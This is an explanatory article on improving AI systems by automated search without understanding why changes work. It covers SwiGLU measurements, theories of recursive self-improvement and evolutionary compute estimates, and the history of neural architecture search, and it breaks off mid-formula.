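# Building better AI systems by automated search without understanding how they work

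## What does it mean to improve AI by search without understanding it?

Automated search improves AI systems by trial and error. A program proposes a change to a model's design, measures how well the changed model does, and keeps the change if the score improved. Because the decision depends only on the score, the program can keep a change without anyone knowing why it helped. People have long worked in much the same way by hand. Since 2025, developers have also had language models propose the changes. These are the systems behind chatbots, and they can write and run code.

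### How a model comes to exist

Nearly all leading AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units loosely modelled on nerve cells. Each connection between units has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The architecture is the fixed design that specifies which operations the network contains and how they connect. The training recipe is everything that turns an untrained architecture into a working model, including the data, the optimizer that adjusts the weights, and the optimizer's settings and schedule.

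A toy example shows which parts of a model people choose and which parts training finds. Suppose someone wants a formula that turns 2 into 6 and picks the form y = w·x, with a single weight w that starts at 2. The formula gives 4, and the squared error is (4 − 6)² = 4. Calculus gives the slope of that error with respect to w, here −8, so a slightly larger w would do better. Gradient descent, the standard training method, moves the weight a small step against the slope. With a step size of 0.05, w goes from 2 to 2.4, the output rises to 4.8 and the error falls to 1.44. After enough repetitions, w settles at 3. A person chose the form y = w·x (the architecture) and the step size (part of the recipe), but gradient descent found the final value of w.

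Large models get their weights in the same way, but they have billions of them and a much harder target. For a language model, the error, or loss, is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct piece of text, averaged over many pieces. A model can do well on its training text partly by memorizing it, so developers also compute the validation loss, which is the loss on text they kept out of training. A lower validation loss is better.

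AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described training as a search in his 2017 essay *Software 2.0*. In his account, the architecture defines a set of possible programs, one for each setting of the weights, and gradient descent searches that set for a program that works. He wrote that the resulting networks work well but that it is very hard to tell how they work. He expected builders in many fields to have to choose between a model with 90% accuracy that they understand and one with 99% accuracy that they don't. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, still described the inner workings of models as poorly understood.

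Ordinary training already contains one search that runs without anyone following its steps. A second search can run around it, over the architecture and the training recipe, and Karpathy noted in 2017 that researchers had begun to try this. Gradient descent computes a slope for every weight, which gives the direction to adjust it. The outer search usually has no slope for a change like "swap this layer for that one", so it has to build, train and score a new model for each change it tests.

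### The search cycle

The outer search repeatedly proposes, evaluates and selects candidates. It proposes a candidate from the search space, which is the set of all candidates it can produce. It evaluates the candidate by training it and giving it a score. It then compares that score with the best so far and starts the next round from whichever candidate scored higher.

Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, published measurements that make a good worked example, although a person proposed the candidates there and no automated search was running. The transformer, the architecture behind most leading models, alternates between attention layers, which move information between positions in a text, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. The feed-forward layer in Shazeer's starting design multiplies its input x by one matrix of weights, sets every negative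 result to zero (an operation called ReLU) and multiplies by a second matrix:

ReLU layer: max(0, xW₁)W₂

Take three candidate replacements. GELU and Swish are smoother curves that do roughly the job of ReLU. SwiGLU changes more. It multiplies the input by two different matrices, passes one of the two results through Swish, and then multiplies the results together, number by number, so that one branch acts as a gate on the other:

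SwiGLU layer: (Swish(xW) ⊗ xV)W₂

The gated layer has three matrices instead of the old layer's two, and the extra weights alone might improve its results. Shazeer therefore cut its width by a third, from 3,072 units to 2,048, which keeps the number of weights and the amount of computation the same as in the old layer. The task was to fill in deleted stretches of text, and the losses on held-out text were as follows.

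| Feed-forward layer | Loss after 65,536 steps | Loss after 524,288 steps |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU (starting design) | 1.997 | 1.677 |
| GELU | 1.983 | 1.679 |
| Swish | 1.994 | 1.683 |
| SwiGLU | 1.944 | 1.636 |

A search that had only these candidates would keep SwiGLU and drop the other two. The gain is small but worth having. If the logarithm is natural, the typical probability the model assigns to the correct piece of text rises from about 18.7% to 19.5%. The next round would start from SwiGLU and look for a candidate that beats 1.636.

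GELU ranks differently in the two columns, though. After the short runs it was ahead of ReLU by 0.014, compared with a spread of about 0.005 between repeated runs of the same design. After the full runs it was behind by 0.002, which is probably noise, since Shazeer trained each design only once at that length. A search that used only short runs and didn't include SwiGLU would have kept GELU and gained nothing. A short run is a proxy evaluation, a measurement that takes less compute than the one that matters and is used in its place. Nearly every search of this kind depends on some proxy.

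Language-model agents can now propose the changes that an automated search tests. Older methods, such as neural architecture search, mostly relied on random variation or evolutionary algorithms to choose the next change, as Fortune (2026) explained in an article on Karpathy's autoresearch, in which an agent rewrites the training code of a small model. Karpathy called the older architecture searches "totally useless by comparison", because an agent can write arbitrary code and learn from earlier experiments. The agent may well have a hypothesis about why its change should help, but the search keeps or rejects the change based only on its score, whether or not the agent's reasoning was sound.

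### Three things called understanding

Shazeer said he had no explanation of why the gated layers work, and ended his conclusion with the well-known line "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence". The line is a joke, but it describes the state of knowledge accurately, and the lack of an explanation did not slow adoption. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists Google's PaLM, Meta's LLaMA and Alibaba's Qwen among the model families that adopted SwiGLU, and *Prox* (2026) calls it the most widely adopted gated variant in modern language models. Still, Raschka's *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* counts it among the minor refinements to a design that has stayed surprisingly similar since 2019.

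In 2020, the field lacked a design explanation, which is an account of why a change to the architecture or recipe improves the resulting models. At least two such explanations have appeared since.

Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*, say the advantage is in the speed of training. When gradient descent corrects a network's error on one example, the network's outputs for other examples shift too. The neural tangent kernel is a table that shows, for every pair of examples, how strongly correcting one shifts the output for the other. If the examples strongly affect one another, some patterns of error shrink quickly and others very slowly. The condition number κ, the ratio of the table's largest eigenvalue to its smallest, measures this unevenness. In the worst case, each training step multiplies the loss by 1 − 1/κ. Cutting the loss to a tenth then takes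 about 22 steps when κ = 10 and about 229 when κ = 100.

Lyu and colleagues show that gating approximately multiplies each entry of the table by the similarity of the two inputs. For random inputs in many dimensions, that similarity is close to 1 between an input and itself and close to 0 between two different inputs, so the entanglement shrinks. In their analysis, κ grows in proportion to n/d without the gate and n/d² with it, where n is the number of examples and d is the number of input dimensions. They prove this for two-layer networks with random inputs in an idealized regime. In experiments that included GPT-2, an early language model, they found that gating left the gap between training loss and held-out loss about the same, which fits the idea that the benefit is speed.

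*Divine Benevolence is an x^2* (Queiruga, 2026) gives a different reason, based on how closely a network of a given size can fit a curve. A ReLU network builds its curve from straight segments. A gated unit multiplies two straight-line functions of x, which produces an x² term, so a gated network can use pieces of parabola. For functions of one variable, doubling the number of units should therefore cut a gated network's error by a factor of eight and an ungated network's by a factor of four. In Queiruga's measurements, error scaled with the number of units to the power of −3.08 for gated networks and −2.13 for ungated ones, close to the predicted −3 and −2. On a dataset of California house prices, however, both kinds of network improved at the same slow rate, and Queiruga acknowledges that the effect may not dominate in large models on real data.

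Neither account has been shown to hold for a frontier language model, and both may be partly right. In both accounts, the multiplication matters most, and Shazeer's figures give that some support. One of his variants multiplies the two branches with no ReLU, Swish or similar curve in the layer. It reached a loss of 1.648, better than all three ungated designs.

An internal explanation describes what one particular trained network computes, and how. Interpretability researchers look for such explanations. They have found, for instance, pairs of attention components in transformers that look back for an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy whatever came after it. This explains some of a finished model's behaviour, but nobody could infer from it that a gated feed-forward layer would lower the loss. Likewise, Lyu and colleagues' proof doesn't explain how a given model adds two numbers.

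Builders can also rely on an empirical regularity, a measured pattern that supports prediction without an explanation of why it holds. The best-known examples are scaling laws, fitted formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and its data. A more modest example is that gated layers outperform ungated ones of equal size. For years, that was all anyone needed to know to choose SwiGLU, a type of gated layer. Lyu and colleagues still describe the reasons for the advantage as unclear at the start of their 2026 paper.

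A search "without understanding" is therefore usually a search without a design explanation or an internal one. It almost always needs regularities, because it has to assume that a design that scores well in a run with little compute will also score well in a run with much more. This assumption held fairly well for Shazeer's eight designs. The five that multiply two branches beat the three ungated designs after both the short and the long runs, and ranked in the same order each time. The order changed only among the ungated designs, whose scores were close together.

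### What counts as a better system

Reports that an AI system has "improved itself" can mean different things. A search might improve the scaffold, which is the program that gives a language model tools, memory and instructions. With better instructions or a better routine for checking answers, the system may solve more problems, but the model's weights don't change. A search over training recipes might instead find a way to train a new model to the old one's ability with half the computation, which saves money but adds no new abilities. A successor system is a newly trained model rather than an improved scaffold, and the case of most interest is a successor that is also more capable than the model before it.

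The same discovery can sometimes be used either to save computation or to build a more capable model. At equal size and computation, Shazeer's gated layers reached a lower loss. A developer could accept the slightly better model, stop training early at the old loss to save computation, or use the saved computation to train a larger model. Small efficiency gains matter to the question of successors because enough of them increase capability, if they add up and persist at larger scale.

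Loss and ability are only loosely correlated, however. When Shazeer trained his models further on tests of language understanding, the average score on one set of tasks, SuperGLUE, was 72.76 with ReLU and 74.56 with SwiGLU. On another set, GLUE, a different gated variant did best, and on a question-answering test one gated layer did slightly worse than ReLU. Shazeer called these results noisy. A search keeps whatever does best on the measure it uses, so a search using a different measure might have chosen a different layer.

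According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training (further training after the initial run) and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from size alone. Post-training changes the model's weights and is part of the training recipe, while extra computation at the time of use can raise scores without a new model.

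It is an open question whether automated search can find changes to architectures and recipes that together produce a more capable successor when nobody can explain why those changes work. If it can't do so indefinitely, a second question is what stops it. The proposals may become too narrow, measurements that use little compute may stop predicting those that use more, or the experiments may become too expensive to continue.

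## Is understanding needed in principle?

Money or better engineering might remove practical obstacles such as narrow proposals, misleading proxies and expensive experiments. An older objection is that nobody can improve a mind far beyond its present abilities without understanding how it works, and this would apply even if experiments were free.

### A program that rewrites itself

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, gave this idea its best-known form in the 2000s. He described a "seed AI", a program of modest ability that understands its own source code and rewrites it. Suppose the program uses an algorithm to store and retrieve memories, and its task is to write a better one. This looks like any other programming problem, except that the program relies on the old algorithm while it works. Installing the new algorithm makes it a slightly better programmer, which helps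 it with the next rewrite.

Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to reinvesting the returns on a bond. If programmers of fixed ability add m units a year to a system that starts at 1, its ability after t years is 1 + mt. If the system does the work itself, and its rate of progress is proportional to its ability, its ability after t years is e^(mt). With m = 0.5, after ten years the first system reaches 6 and the second about 148. Each rewrite might also bring smaller gains than the last. Yudkowsky expected self-improvement either to stall or to accelerate rapidly, and thought steady growth would require an unlikely coincidence.

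The plan depends on understanding, because the program must identify what a piece of its code is for before it can safely replace it. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, is an extreme case, since it changes its code only after proving that the change will be an improvement. The philosopher David Chalmers noted in *The Singularity* (2010) that nobody had implemented one and that the practical obstacles were large.

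A trained neural network doesn't allow this kind of rewriting. Its abilities are stored in billions of unlabeled weights, and nobody can find a leading model's memory routine and replace it with a better one. Gradient descent, which is just more training, is the only reliable way to learn how the weights should change.

This gives a reason to doubt rapid self-improvement. If the first highly capable systems are trained networks, they can't quickly rewrite themselves. They can help to train successors, but each successor needs its own expensive training run. Sceptics also argue from the theory of computation, which shows that some problems require a minimum amount of computation whatever algorithm is used. For example, sorting a million items by comparing pairs takes at least 18 million comparisons in the worst case. If intelligence has similar limits, each further gain in ability needs disproportionately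 more computation.

That second argument is weaker than it looks. A limit on how difficulty grows with problem size does not restrict constant factors, and a program that runs ten thousand times faster is a great improvement even if the same limit applies. People also learn language from far less text than current models need, so more data-efficient learning methods must exist.

### Editing the source instead

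A more direct answer to the argument from unreadable weights is that a network can be improved by editing the code that produces them. Weights resemble compiled code, the machine instructions that a compiler generates from a programmer's source code. Programmers rarely patch compiled code and instead edit the source and compile it again. A network's source is the code that defines its architecture, gathers its data, trains it, and forms the scaffold around the finished model. People and language models can read all of this code. Editing it and retraining produces a successor instead of changing the original system, but the improvements can still build on each other if the successor is better at making the next edit.

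This answer refutes the claim that opaque weights rule out self-improvement. But the comparison with compilers fails in one respect, because a programmer can often work out from the source what the compiled program will do, while nobody can work out from a training script what the trained model will be able to do. Shazeer's gated layer is one line of mathematics, yet he still had to train models with it to learn that it helped. So a search over readable source can do without an internal explanation, but it still needs either a design explanation or a measurement.

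A 2021 essay, *DL towards the unaligned Recursive Self-Optimization attractor* (DL is deep learning), goes further, arguing that a system that keeps reorganizing its own circuitry, which takes the place of source code, doesn't need to read research papers or discuss ideas with people. Its author cites computer vision, where networks that learned their own features displaced hand-designed feature detectors, and AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned from scratch, without human games, and outperformed its predecessor. The author expected automated search to replace the hand design of architectures and learning algorithms too during the 2020s, but admitted that such searches hadn't yet come to dominate. Go is a favourable case, however, because every game ends in an exact result that takes almost no effort to obtain, while a proposed training recipe has no such score.

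In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, K. Eric Drexler questioned the picture of a single system improving itself. AI development consists of tasks such as collecting data, designing architectures, training models and testing them. Developers can automate these tasks piece by piece with many specialised systems, so that AI helps to improve AI technology without any system modifying itself. Understanding also becomes less pressing, because no single participant needs a complete account of the product, and human laboratories already divide up their knowledge in this way.

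### Extendible methods

Chalmers asked, more abstractly, when a human-level AI would lead to a more intelligent one. His answer depends on what he called an extendible method, one that can easily be improved to produce more intelligent systems. If such a method produces the first human-level AI, someone will soon be able to improve it, and the improved method will produce a system above human level. Both steps follow from the definition. The open question is whether the first method to produce human-level AI will be extendible.

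Some methods of creating human-level intelligence can't be extended to create greater intelligence. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence every day, but Chalmers pointed out that getting better at sex doesn't produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain into software, neuron by neuron, has a similar limit, because even a perfect copy is only as intelligent as the original. Chalmers allowed that brain copies could help indirectly. They might run faster than people or work in large groups, and researchers might modify them or learn from them how thinking works. But some other method would have to supply the extra intelligence. He thought programming, machine learning and artificial evolution were likely to be extendible, because developers can improve the learning or evolutionary algorithm and run it for longer.

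Nothing in the definition requires understanding. Someone could copy a brain with little idea of how it thinks, but they might then be stuck because they would have nothing obvious to adjust. In machine learning, a developer can adjust many things, including size, data, architecture and optimizer, and measure the result of each change. Language models may still be limited a little in a similar way, because their training begins with predicting text that people wrote. Further training on problems with checkable answers has no obvious limit of this kind.

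Chalmers's definition depends heavily on the word "easily", and a method might be easy to extend twice and hard to extend a third time. To get from one improvement to a long series, he also had to assume that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He called this the proportionality thesis and regarded it as the most promising place to attack his argument. Suppose a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The gains continue forever but compound to a total of only about 21%.

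Chalmers also restated the argument without referring to intelligence. This version requires only some capacity, perhaps programming ability, that helps a system create other systems with more of the same capacity. This condition is demanding for an automated search, because a recipe that lowers validation loss starts a chain of improvements only if models with lower loss are also better at finding the next recipe.

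### Evolution as a precedent

Evolution produced human intelligence by variation and selection, without anyone understanding how the process worked. Chalmers inferred that engineers must be able to produce intelligence too, and should do so much faster because they also have foresight.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, found a gap in this reasoning. Whether intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, every intelligent observer lives on a planet where it evolved. The mere fact that people evolved may therefore be no evidence of how hard it was for intelligence to evolve.

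How much this matters depends on how people should reason from their own existence, which is disputed. Under the self-sampling assumption, they should reason as if they were a random draw from all observers of their kind. All evolved observers see that intelligence evolved, so this observation doesn't favour either easy or hard evolution. Under the self-indication assumption, people should also favour hypotheses on which more observers like them exist. This favours easy evolution by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, enough to outweigh almost any other evidence. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that such a strong conclusion from almost no data may seem objectionable.

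They therefore looked for evidence that isn't subject to this selection effect. Observers must find that intelligence evolved once in their own ancestry, but they won't necessarily find that it evolved elsewhere. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses developed memory and tool use independently. Crows and elephants also evolved their intelligence separately from humans. These cases are evidence that getting from the first nervous systems to fairly clever animals wasn't extremely difficult. They don't show how hard it was for nervous systems to evolve in the first place, or for human intelligence to evolve from intelligence like that of crows.

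The timing of human evolution is also evidence about how many very improbable steps intelligence required. Suppose it required n steps in sequence, each so improbable that it would normally take longer than the Earth stays habitable. The chance of finishing all of them within a time t then grows as tⁿ. People appeared roughly 80% of the way through the Earth's habitable period. With seven such steps, only 0.8⁷, or 21%, of the planets where intelligence evolved would have produced it this early, and with twenty steps only about 1%. So the number of very hard steps was probably small, and the same model makes it likely that at most one came after the human and chimpanzee lines split. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect weakens the argument from evolution but does not defeat it.

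### What evolution cost

A blind process can produce intelligence, but running one may take more computation than is practical. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report on when AI might transform the world, estimated how much computation evolution used by multiplying two rough numbers, its duration and the computation per second. Animals with neurons have existed for some 600 million years, or about 2 × 10¹⁶ seconds, rounded here to 10¹⁶. Cotra assumed that 10²¹ creatures with brains like those of tiny worms called nematodes were alive at any given moment, each performing 10,000 operations per second. That makes 10²⁵ operations per second and 10⁴¹ in total.

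In mid-2026 the research institute Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Newer models may have used more, since developers don't always publish the figure. The operation count for evolution is 200 trillion times as large as Grok 4's. If training runs keep growing about fivefold a year, the rate Epoch AI has measured since 2020, they would close the gap in another 20 years, though developers may not be able to afford runs that large.

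Shulman and Bostrom had arrived at a much wider range. They estimated that simulating 10²⁵ neurons over a billion years of evolution in a single year would take 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second, or 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ operations in total. The bottom of the range looks a thousand times too low on their own inputs. Even one operation per second for each neuron would require 10³⁴ operations per second, or about 3 × 10⁴¹ over the year, which is close to Cotra's total.

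All these figures cover only brains. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objects that a simulation would also have to include the world the brains react to. A world like the video game Minecraft's needs perhaps 500 billion operations per second, which is negligible by comparison, but a planet with a realistic atmosphere might need far more computation than the brains. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that so much realism is necessary, and think that an artificial environment designed to reward reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature.

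Other corrections lower the estimate. Natural selection didn't specifically favor intelligence, and much of it went into things like the contest between immune systems and parasites. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. An engineer could avoid much of this waste, but Shulman and Bostrom found no basis for saying whether the saving would be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* lists objections that push the estimate in both directions, several of them unquantified. Cotra gave this estimate only a 10% weight in her forecast, and it is more useful as evidence that blind search can work than as a guide to how much compute it needs.

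### How much information a choice conveys

Evolution needed an enormous number of trials partly because selection extracts little information from each one. If a search keeps the best of N candidates and discards all other information from the test, it gains at most log₂ N bits, because there are only N possible outcomes. That is about 10 bits for 1,000 candidates and about 20 for a million. Each doubling of the number of candidates adds only one bit.

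Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate by Eric Baum that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have ever lived. If evolution had drawn 10⁴⁰ genomes at random and kept the best, that choice would have provided 133 bits of information. A letter of DNA carries two bits, so this would fix about 66 of the human genome's three billion letters. Baum used his estimate to argue that evolution can't have worked by brute force.

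Evolution gets much further by accumulating small selections than by making one large one, and an automated search can do the same. Picking the best of a thousand experiments run in one batch yields at most 10 bits of information. Ten rounds of a hundred, each starting from the last winner, yield up to 66. If the search tests one change at a time and keeps or rejects it, each test yields at most one bit when half the changes succeed, and less otherwise. When one change in twenty succeeds, a test yields about 0.29 bits and a thousand tests about 290. Noise in the scores reduces all these figures.

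Gradient descent gets far more information from each calculation than trial and error does. For a network with a billion weights, one calculation gives a slope for every weight and takes only a few times as much computation as running the network. The slopes are noisy and partly redundant, so they amount to fewer than a billion independent facts. The advantage is still large enough to explain why developers don't train large networks by trying random weights and keeping the best.

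But the outer search only has to find an architecture and a training recipe, which have short descriptions. It doesn't have to supply the weights. Biology is similar. The human genome holds at most six billion bits, far too few to list the strengths of the about one hundred trillion connections in the brain, and learning during life supplies much of the rest. A few bits can also make a big difference. The choice among the eight feed-forward layers that Shazeer compared conveyed at most three bits of information, and several major model families have used the result.

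The difficulty of the outer search depends heavily on how its score changes with partial success. Suppose a better design requires 30 yes-or-no choices to be right. If each right choice raises the score on its own, 30 tests are enough after a first measurement. If the score improves only when all 30 are right, a blind search may need a billion. Neither search uses an explanation of why the design works. The correct design contains 30 bits in both cases, so counting bits can't show which case the space of AI designs resembles.

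The limit of log₂ N also leaves out what the proposer already knew. Shazeer combined gates and curves that other researchers had found useful, rather than testing random formulas. A proposer can also learn from the failures, since a full ranking of 1,000 candidates carries up to 8,500 bits, compared with 10 for the winner alone. An explanation could improve the proposals, but so could an empirical regularity or a habit picked up from published papers. Any knowledge that raises the odds of a good proposal from one in a million to one in a thousand saves ten bits and reduces the number of experiments needed by 99.9%.

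## What did automated search find before language models ran it?

For years before language models could propose changes, researchers ran automated searches for better architectures, optimizers and learning algorithms. They generated candidates using random variation, evolution or small neural networks built for the purpose. Several searches found designs that matched or slightly beat the best human ones. But later tests showed that much of the improvement came from what people had supplied, mainly a well-chosen set of candidate designs and a good training procedure.

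Most of this work was neural architecture search. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) divides such a search into three parts: the search space, a search method that picks the next architecture to try, and an evaluation method that scores it after full training or with a proxy.

Suppose a network has ten layers and each layer can use one of four operations. The search space then holds 4¹⁰ architectures, about a million. If one training run takes an hour on one GPU (the type of chip that trains most neural networks), scoring them all would take 120 years. A better search method would find a good architecture in fewer runs, and an evaluation that needs less compute would shorten each run. Someone who knows the field could also remove the worst operations from the options, so that even a randomly chosen architecture does well. Any of these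 changes can lead to a better network, so it is hard to tell how much the search method itself contributed.

Researchers mostly compared their searches on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. The usual score is the error rate on 10,000 test images kept out of both training and search, so a difference of 0.1 percentage points is ten images.

### A network that designs networks

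In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) used one neural network, the controller, to design other neural networks. According to *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of 1,000 papers, their result started the field's modern revival.

The controller generates an architecture as a sequence of choices, each depending on the ones before it. For every layer it picks the height and width of the filters (1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels each) and their number (24, 36, 48 or 64). A filter is a small grid of weights that slides across an image and responds to a pattern such as an edge. The controller also picks which earlier layers feed directly into the new one. Even ignoring those connections, each layer has 64 options, so there are about 10²⁷ possible networks of 15 layers.

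A program then builds the network, called the child, and trains it for 50 passes through 45,000 images. It measures the child's accuracy on 5,000 other images, and the reward is the cube of the best accuracy from the last five passes. Cubing enlarges differences between high accuracies, so a rise from 90% to 92% increases the reward by 0.05 instead of 0.02.

The last step is to improve the controller. Gradient descent can't do this directly, because a choice such as "use 5 instead of 3" has no slope. Zoph and Le used reinforcement learning, which makes choices more likely when a high reward follows them. The controller's weights move in this direction:

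(R − b) ∇ log P(a₁, …, a_T)

Here R is the child's reward, b is a running average of earlier results, and P is the probability that the controller gave its choices a₁ to a_T. All the choices that produced a child become more likely if it did better than average and less likely if it did worse. A poor choice in a good network gets the same credit as the others, so the estimate is very noisy and the controller has to average over many children.

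Zoph and Le's search trained 12,800 candidate networks, 800 at a time on 800 GPUs. The best one misclassified 3.65% of test images, compared with 3.74% for DenseNet, a similar network designed by people. The difference was nine images out of 10,000, and a newer version of DenseNet had already reached 3.46%.

People did much of the design and tuning. The controller's first design, with no layers that shrink the image, had an error of 5.50%. Zoph and Le then placed two such layers at fixed depths, changed the numbers of filters the controller could choose from, and had it plan the network in blocks of three layers. The error fell to 4.47%. To reach 3.65%, they added 40 filters to every layer by hand, which raised the number of weights from 7.1 million to 37.4 million. They also tuned the learning rate and other settings after the search. The controller did contribute, since it found better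 architectures than random search did in a control experiment on text.

That text experiment used the Penn Treebank, a small standard collection, and looked for a recurrent cell, the unit that a network applies to each word in turn. Results were measured in perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 62 means that the model is as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among 62 equally likely ones. The discovered cell reached 62.4, compared with 66.0 for the best earlier result. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (Pham, Guan and colleagues, 2018) later compared it with an LSTM, the standard cell since the 1990s, for which other researchers had only searched for better settings. The LSTM reached 59.5 with less than half as many weights, so tuning the settings of an old architecture had gained more than searching for a new one.

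The search also took a great deal of computation, although sources disagree on how much. *Neural Architecture Search* reports two weeks on 800 GPUs, while Pham and colleagues report three to four weeks. The total is therefore between 11,200 and 22,400 GPU-days, where a GPU-day is one GPU running for a day.

### Evolution in place of a controller

In follow-up work, Zoph and others soon made the problem smaller by introducing the NASNet search space, which covers only the cell, a small block of operations. People choose the network's overall layout in advance and fill it with copies of the cell. The search can then run on small networks and small images, and people enlarge the result by stacking more copies and adding filters.

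Real, Aggarwal and colleagues used evolution to search this space in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (2018). Their program starts with 100 random architectures and trains them all. In each cycle, it draws 25 from the population and copies the most accurate one with a single random change, either a swapped operation or a rerouted connection. It trains this child for 25 passes, adds it to the population and removes the oldest member.

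"Regularization" in the title refers to removing the oldest member instead of the worst. Training is noisy, so a mediocre architecture sometimes gets a high score by luck. If the program removed only poor performers, the lucky architecture could stay for the whole experiment and leave many descendants. With a fixed lifespan, a design survives only if copies of it score well when the program trains them again. Real and colleagues conjecture that this is why removal by age helps. They tested the idea on an artificial problem in which noise was the only difficulty, and removal by age did work better.

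Each experiment trained 20,000 networks on 450 GPUs for about seven days, or 3,150 GPU-days. The best design, AmoebaNet-A, had a CIFAR-10 error of 3.34%, compared with 3.41% for NASNet-A, the best cell from the earlier reinforcement-learning search. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, AmoebaNet-A classified 82.8% correctly, compared with 82.7% for a NASNet-A of about the same size and 81.5% for the best human design in the comparison. A version of AmoebaNet-A more than five times as large set a record of 83.9%.

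Real and colleagues also ran evolution, reinforcement learning and random search five times each under the same conditions. Evolution was ahead early on, and reinforcement learning caught up by the end. Both beat random search.

The blind search by Real and colleagues led to a small piece of knowledge. The evolved cells had about three standard deviations more connections into their output than random cells. Real and colleagues then deliberately varied this number and found that accuracy rose with it, a pattern that a person could use in later designs.

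### Cheaper ways to score a candidate

Zoph and Le's program trained each candidate network from scratch, recorded its accuracy and discarded its weights. ENAS, a method by Pham and colleagues, reuses the weights. Every candidate is a path through one large network that contains all the options, and candidates that use the same operation in the same place share its weights. The program can therefore score a new candidate without training it separately. It alternates between training the shared weights and training the controller. At the end, it trains the most promising architecture from scratch.

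ENAS needed about half a day on one GPU and found a cell with an error of 3.54%. However, evaluating candidates with shared weights is an imperfect proxy for training each one properly. The same weights have to serve every candidate, and *Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019) notes that this keeps any single architecture from performing at its best. A candidate's rank under shared weights may therefore differ from its rank after proper training.

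Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, removed the controller as well and gave the architecture a slope. At each connection in the cell, their method runs all eight operations on the menu and blends the results. Every operation o has an adjustable score α, and its share of the blend is

share of o = exp(α_o) / (sum of exp(α) over all the operations)

If three operations all have a score of 0, each contributes a third. If the first score rises to 1, the shares become 58%, 21% and 21%. A small change in a score makes a small change in the output, so gradient descent can adjust the architecture just as it adjusts weights.

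The two adjustments serve different goals, and Liu and colleagues write the problem on two levels:

minimize over α: L_val(w*(α), α)

where w*(α) = the weights w that minimize L_train(w, α)

The inner line trains the weights w on the training data for a given architecture α. The outer line looks for the architecture whose trained weights have the lowest validation loss. An exact solution would require complete training after every small change to α. DARTS instead estimates the effect of training from a single step:

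w*(α) ≈ w − ξ ∇L_train(w, α)

Here ξ is the step size. The program adjusts α to lower the validation loss at those estimated weights, then adjusts w to lower the training loss, and repeats. At the end, it keeps only the two strongest connections into each point of the cell.

Separating the data matters. When Liu and colleagues adjusted weights and architecture on the same pooled images, the resulting cell had an error of 4.16%, worse than the 3.29% of the best of 24 random cells. The researchers suspect that the architecture had overfit to peculiarities of the training images, as weights do when a model memorizes.

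The table compares these designs on CIFAR-10. Cutout is a training trick that blanks out a random square in each image. Only results in the same column can be compared fairly.

| Design | Found by | Weights (millions) | Error without cutout | Error with cutout | Search cost (GPU-days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | people | 26 | 3.46% | 2.56% | – |
| Zoph and Le's network | controller | 37 | 3.65% | – | 11,200–22,400 |
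| NASNet-A | controller | 3.3 | 3.41% | 2.65% | 1,350–2,000 |
| AmoebaNet-A | evolution | 3.2 | 3.34% | 3.12% | 3,150 |
| ENAS | controller, shared weights | 4.6 | 3.54% | 2.89% | 0.5 |
| DARTS | gradient descent | 3.3 | – | 2.76% | 4 |
| Best of 24 random cells | chance | 3.2 | – | 3.29% | 4 |

The computation needed for a search fell by a factor of several thousand in about two years, with little loss of accuracy. The cells found by search also did almost as well as DenseNet with about an eighth of its weights. But cutout, a technique that people invented and that is unrelated to the architecture, lowered the error of NASNet-A by 0.76 points and that of ENAS by 0.65. Both reductions are larger than the difference in error between the two cells, which is no more than 0.24 points.

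### How much did the search contribute?

Random search is the natural control. If an elaborate method finds nothing better than a random draw from the same search space with the same training, then the space or the training explains its results. Early comparisons with random sampling were often weak. Pham and colleagues, for instance, trained only one randomly drawn pair of cells instead of running a random search. That pair had an error of 6.77%, compared with 3.54% for the pair their method found.

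Li and Talwalkar tested random search with about as much computation as DARTS used. Their program draws architectures at random, trains many of them briefly, stops the worst and continues training the others. On images, it found a network with an error of 2.85%, about the same as the 2.89% of ENAS, though ENAS used less computation. On the Penn Treebank, it reached a perplexity of 56.4. Li and Talwalkar give 56.3 as the published result for ENAS, but they could not reproduce it with the code its inventors had released. DARTS did slightly better than random search. Li and Talwalkar then combined random search with shared weights, without a controller. This version did about as well as DARTS on images and set a record among architecture searches on the Penn Treebank.

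They also checked whether others could repeat the published results. Of 12 papers that had introduced new search methods at leading conferences since 2018, none supplied everything needed to repeat its results exactly, and most reported only the best architecture from what was probably a single run. Such a result is weak evidence for a method when repeated runs differ as much as competing methods do.

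Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, widened the test to eight methods and five sets of images. For each method they trained eight architectures that it had found and eight random ones from its own search space, with the same training recipe. The measure was the relative improvement,

RI = 100 × (A_search − A_random) / A_random

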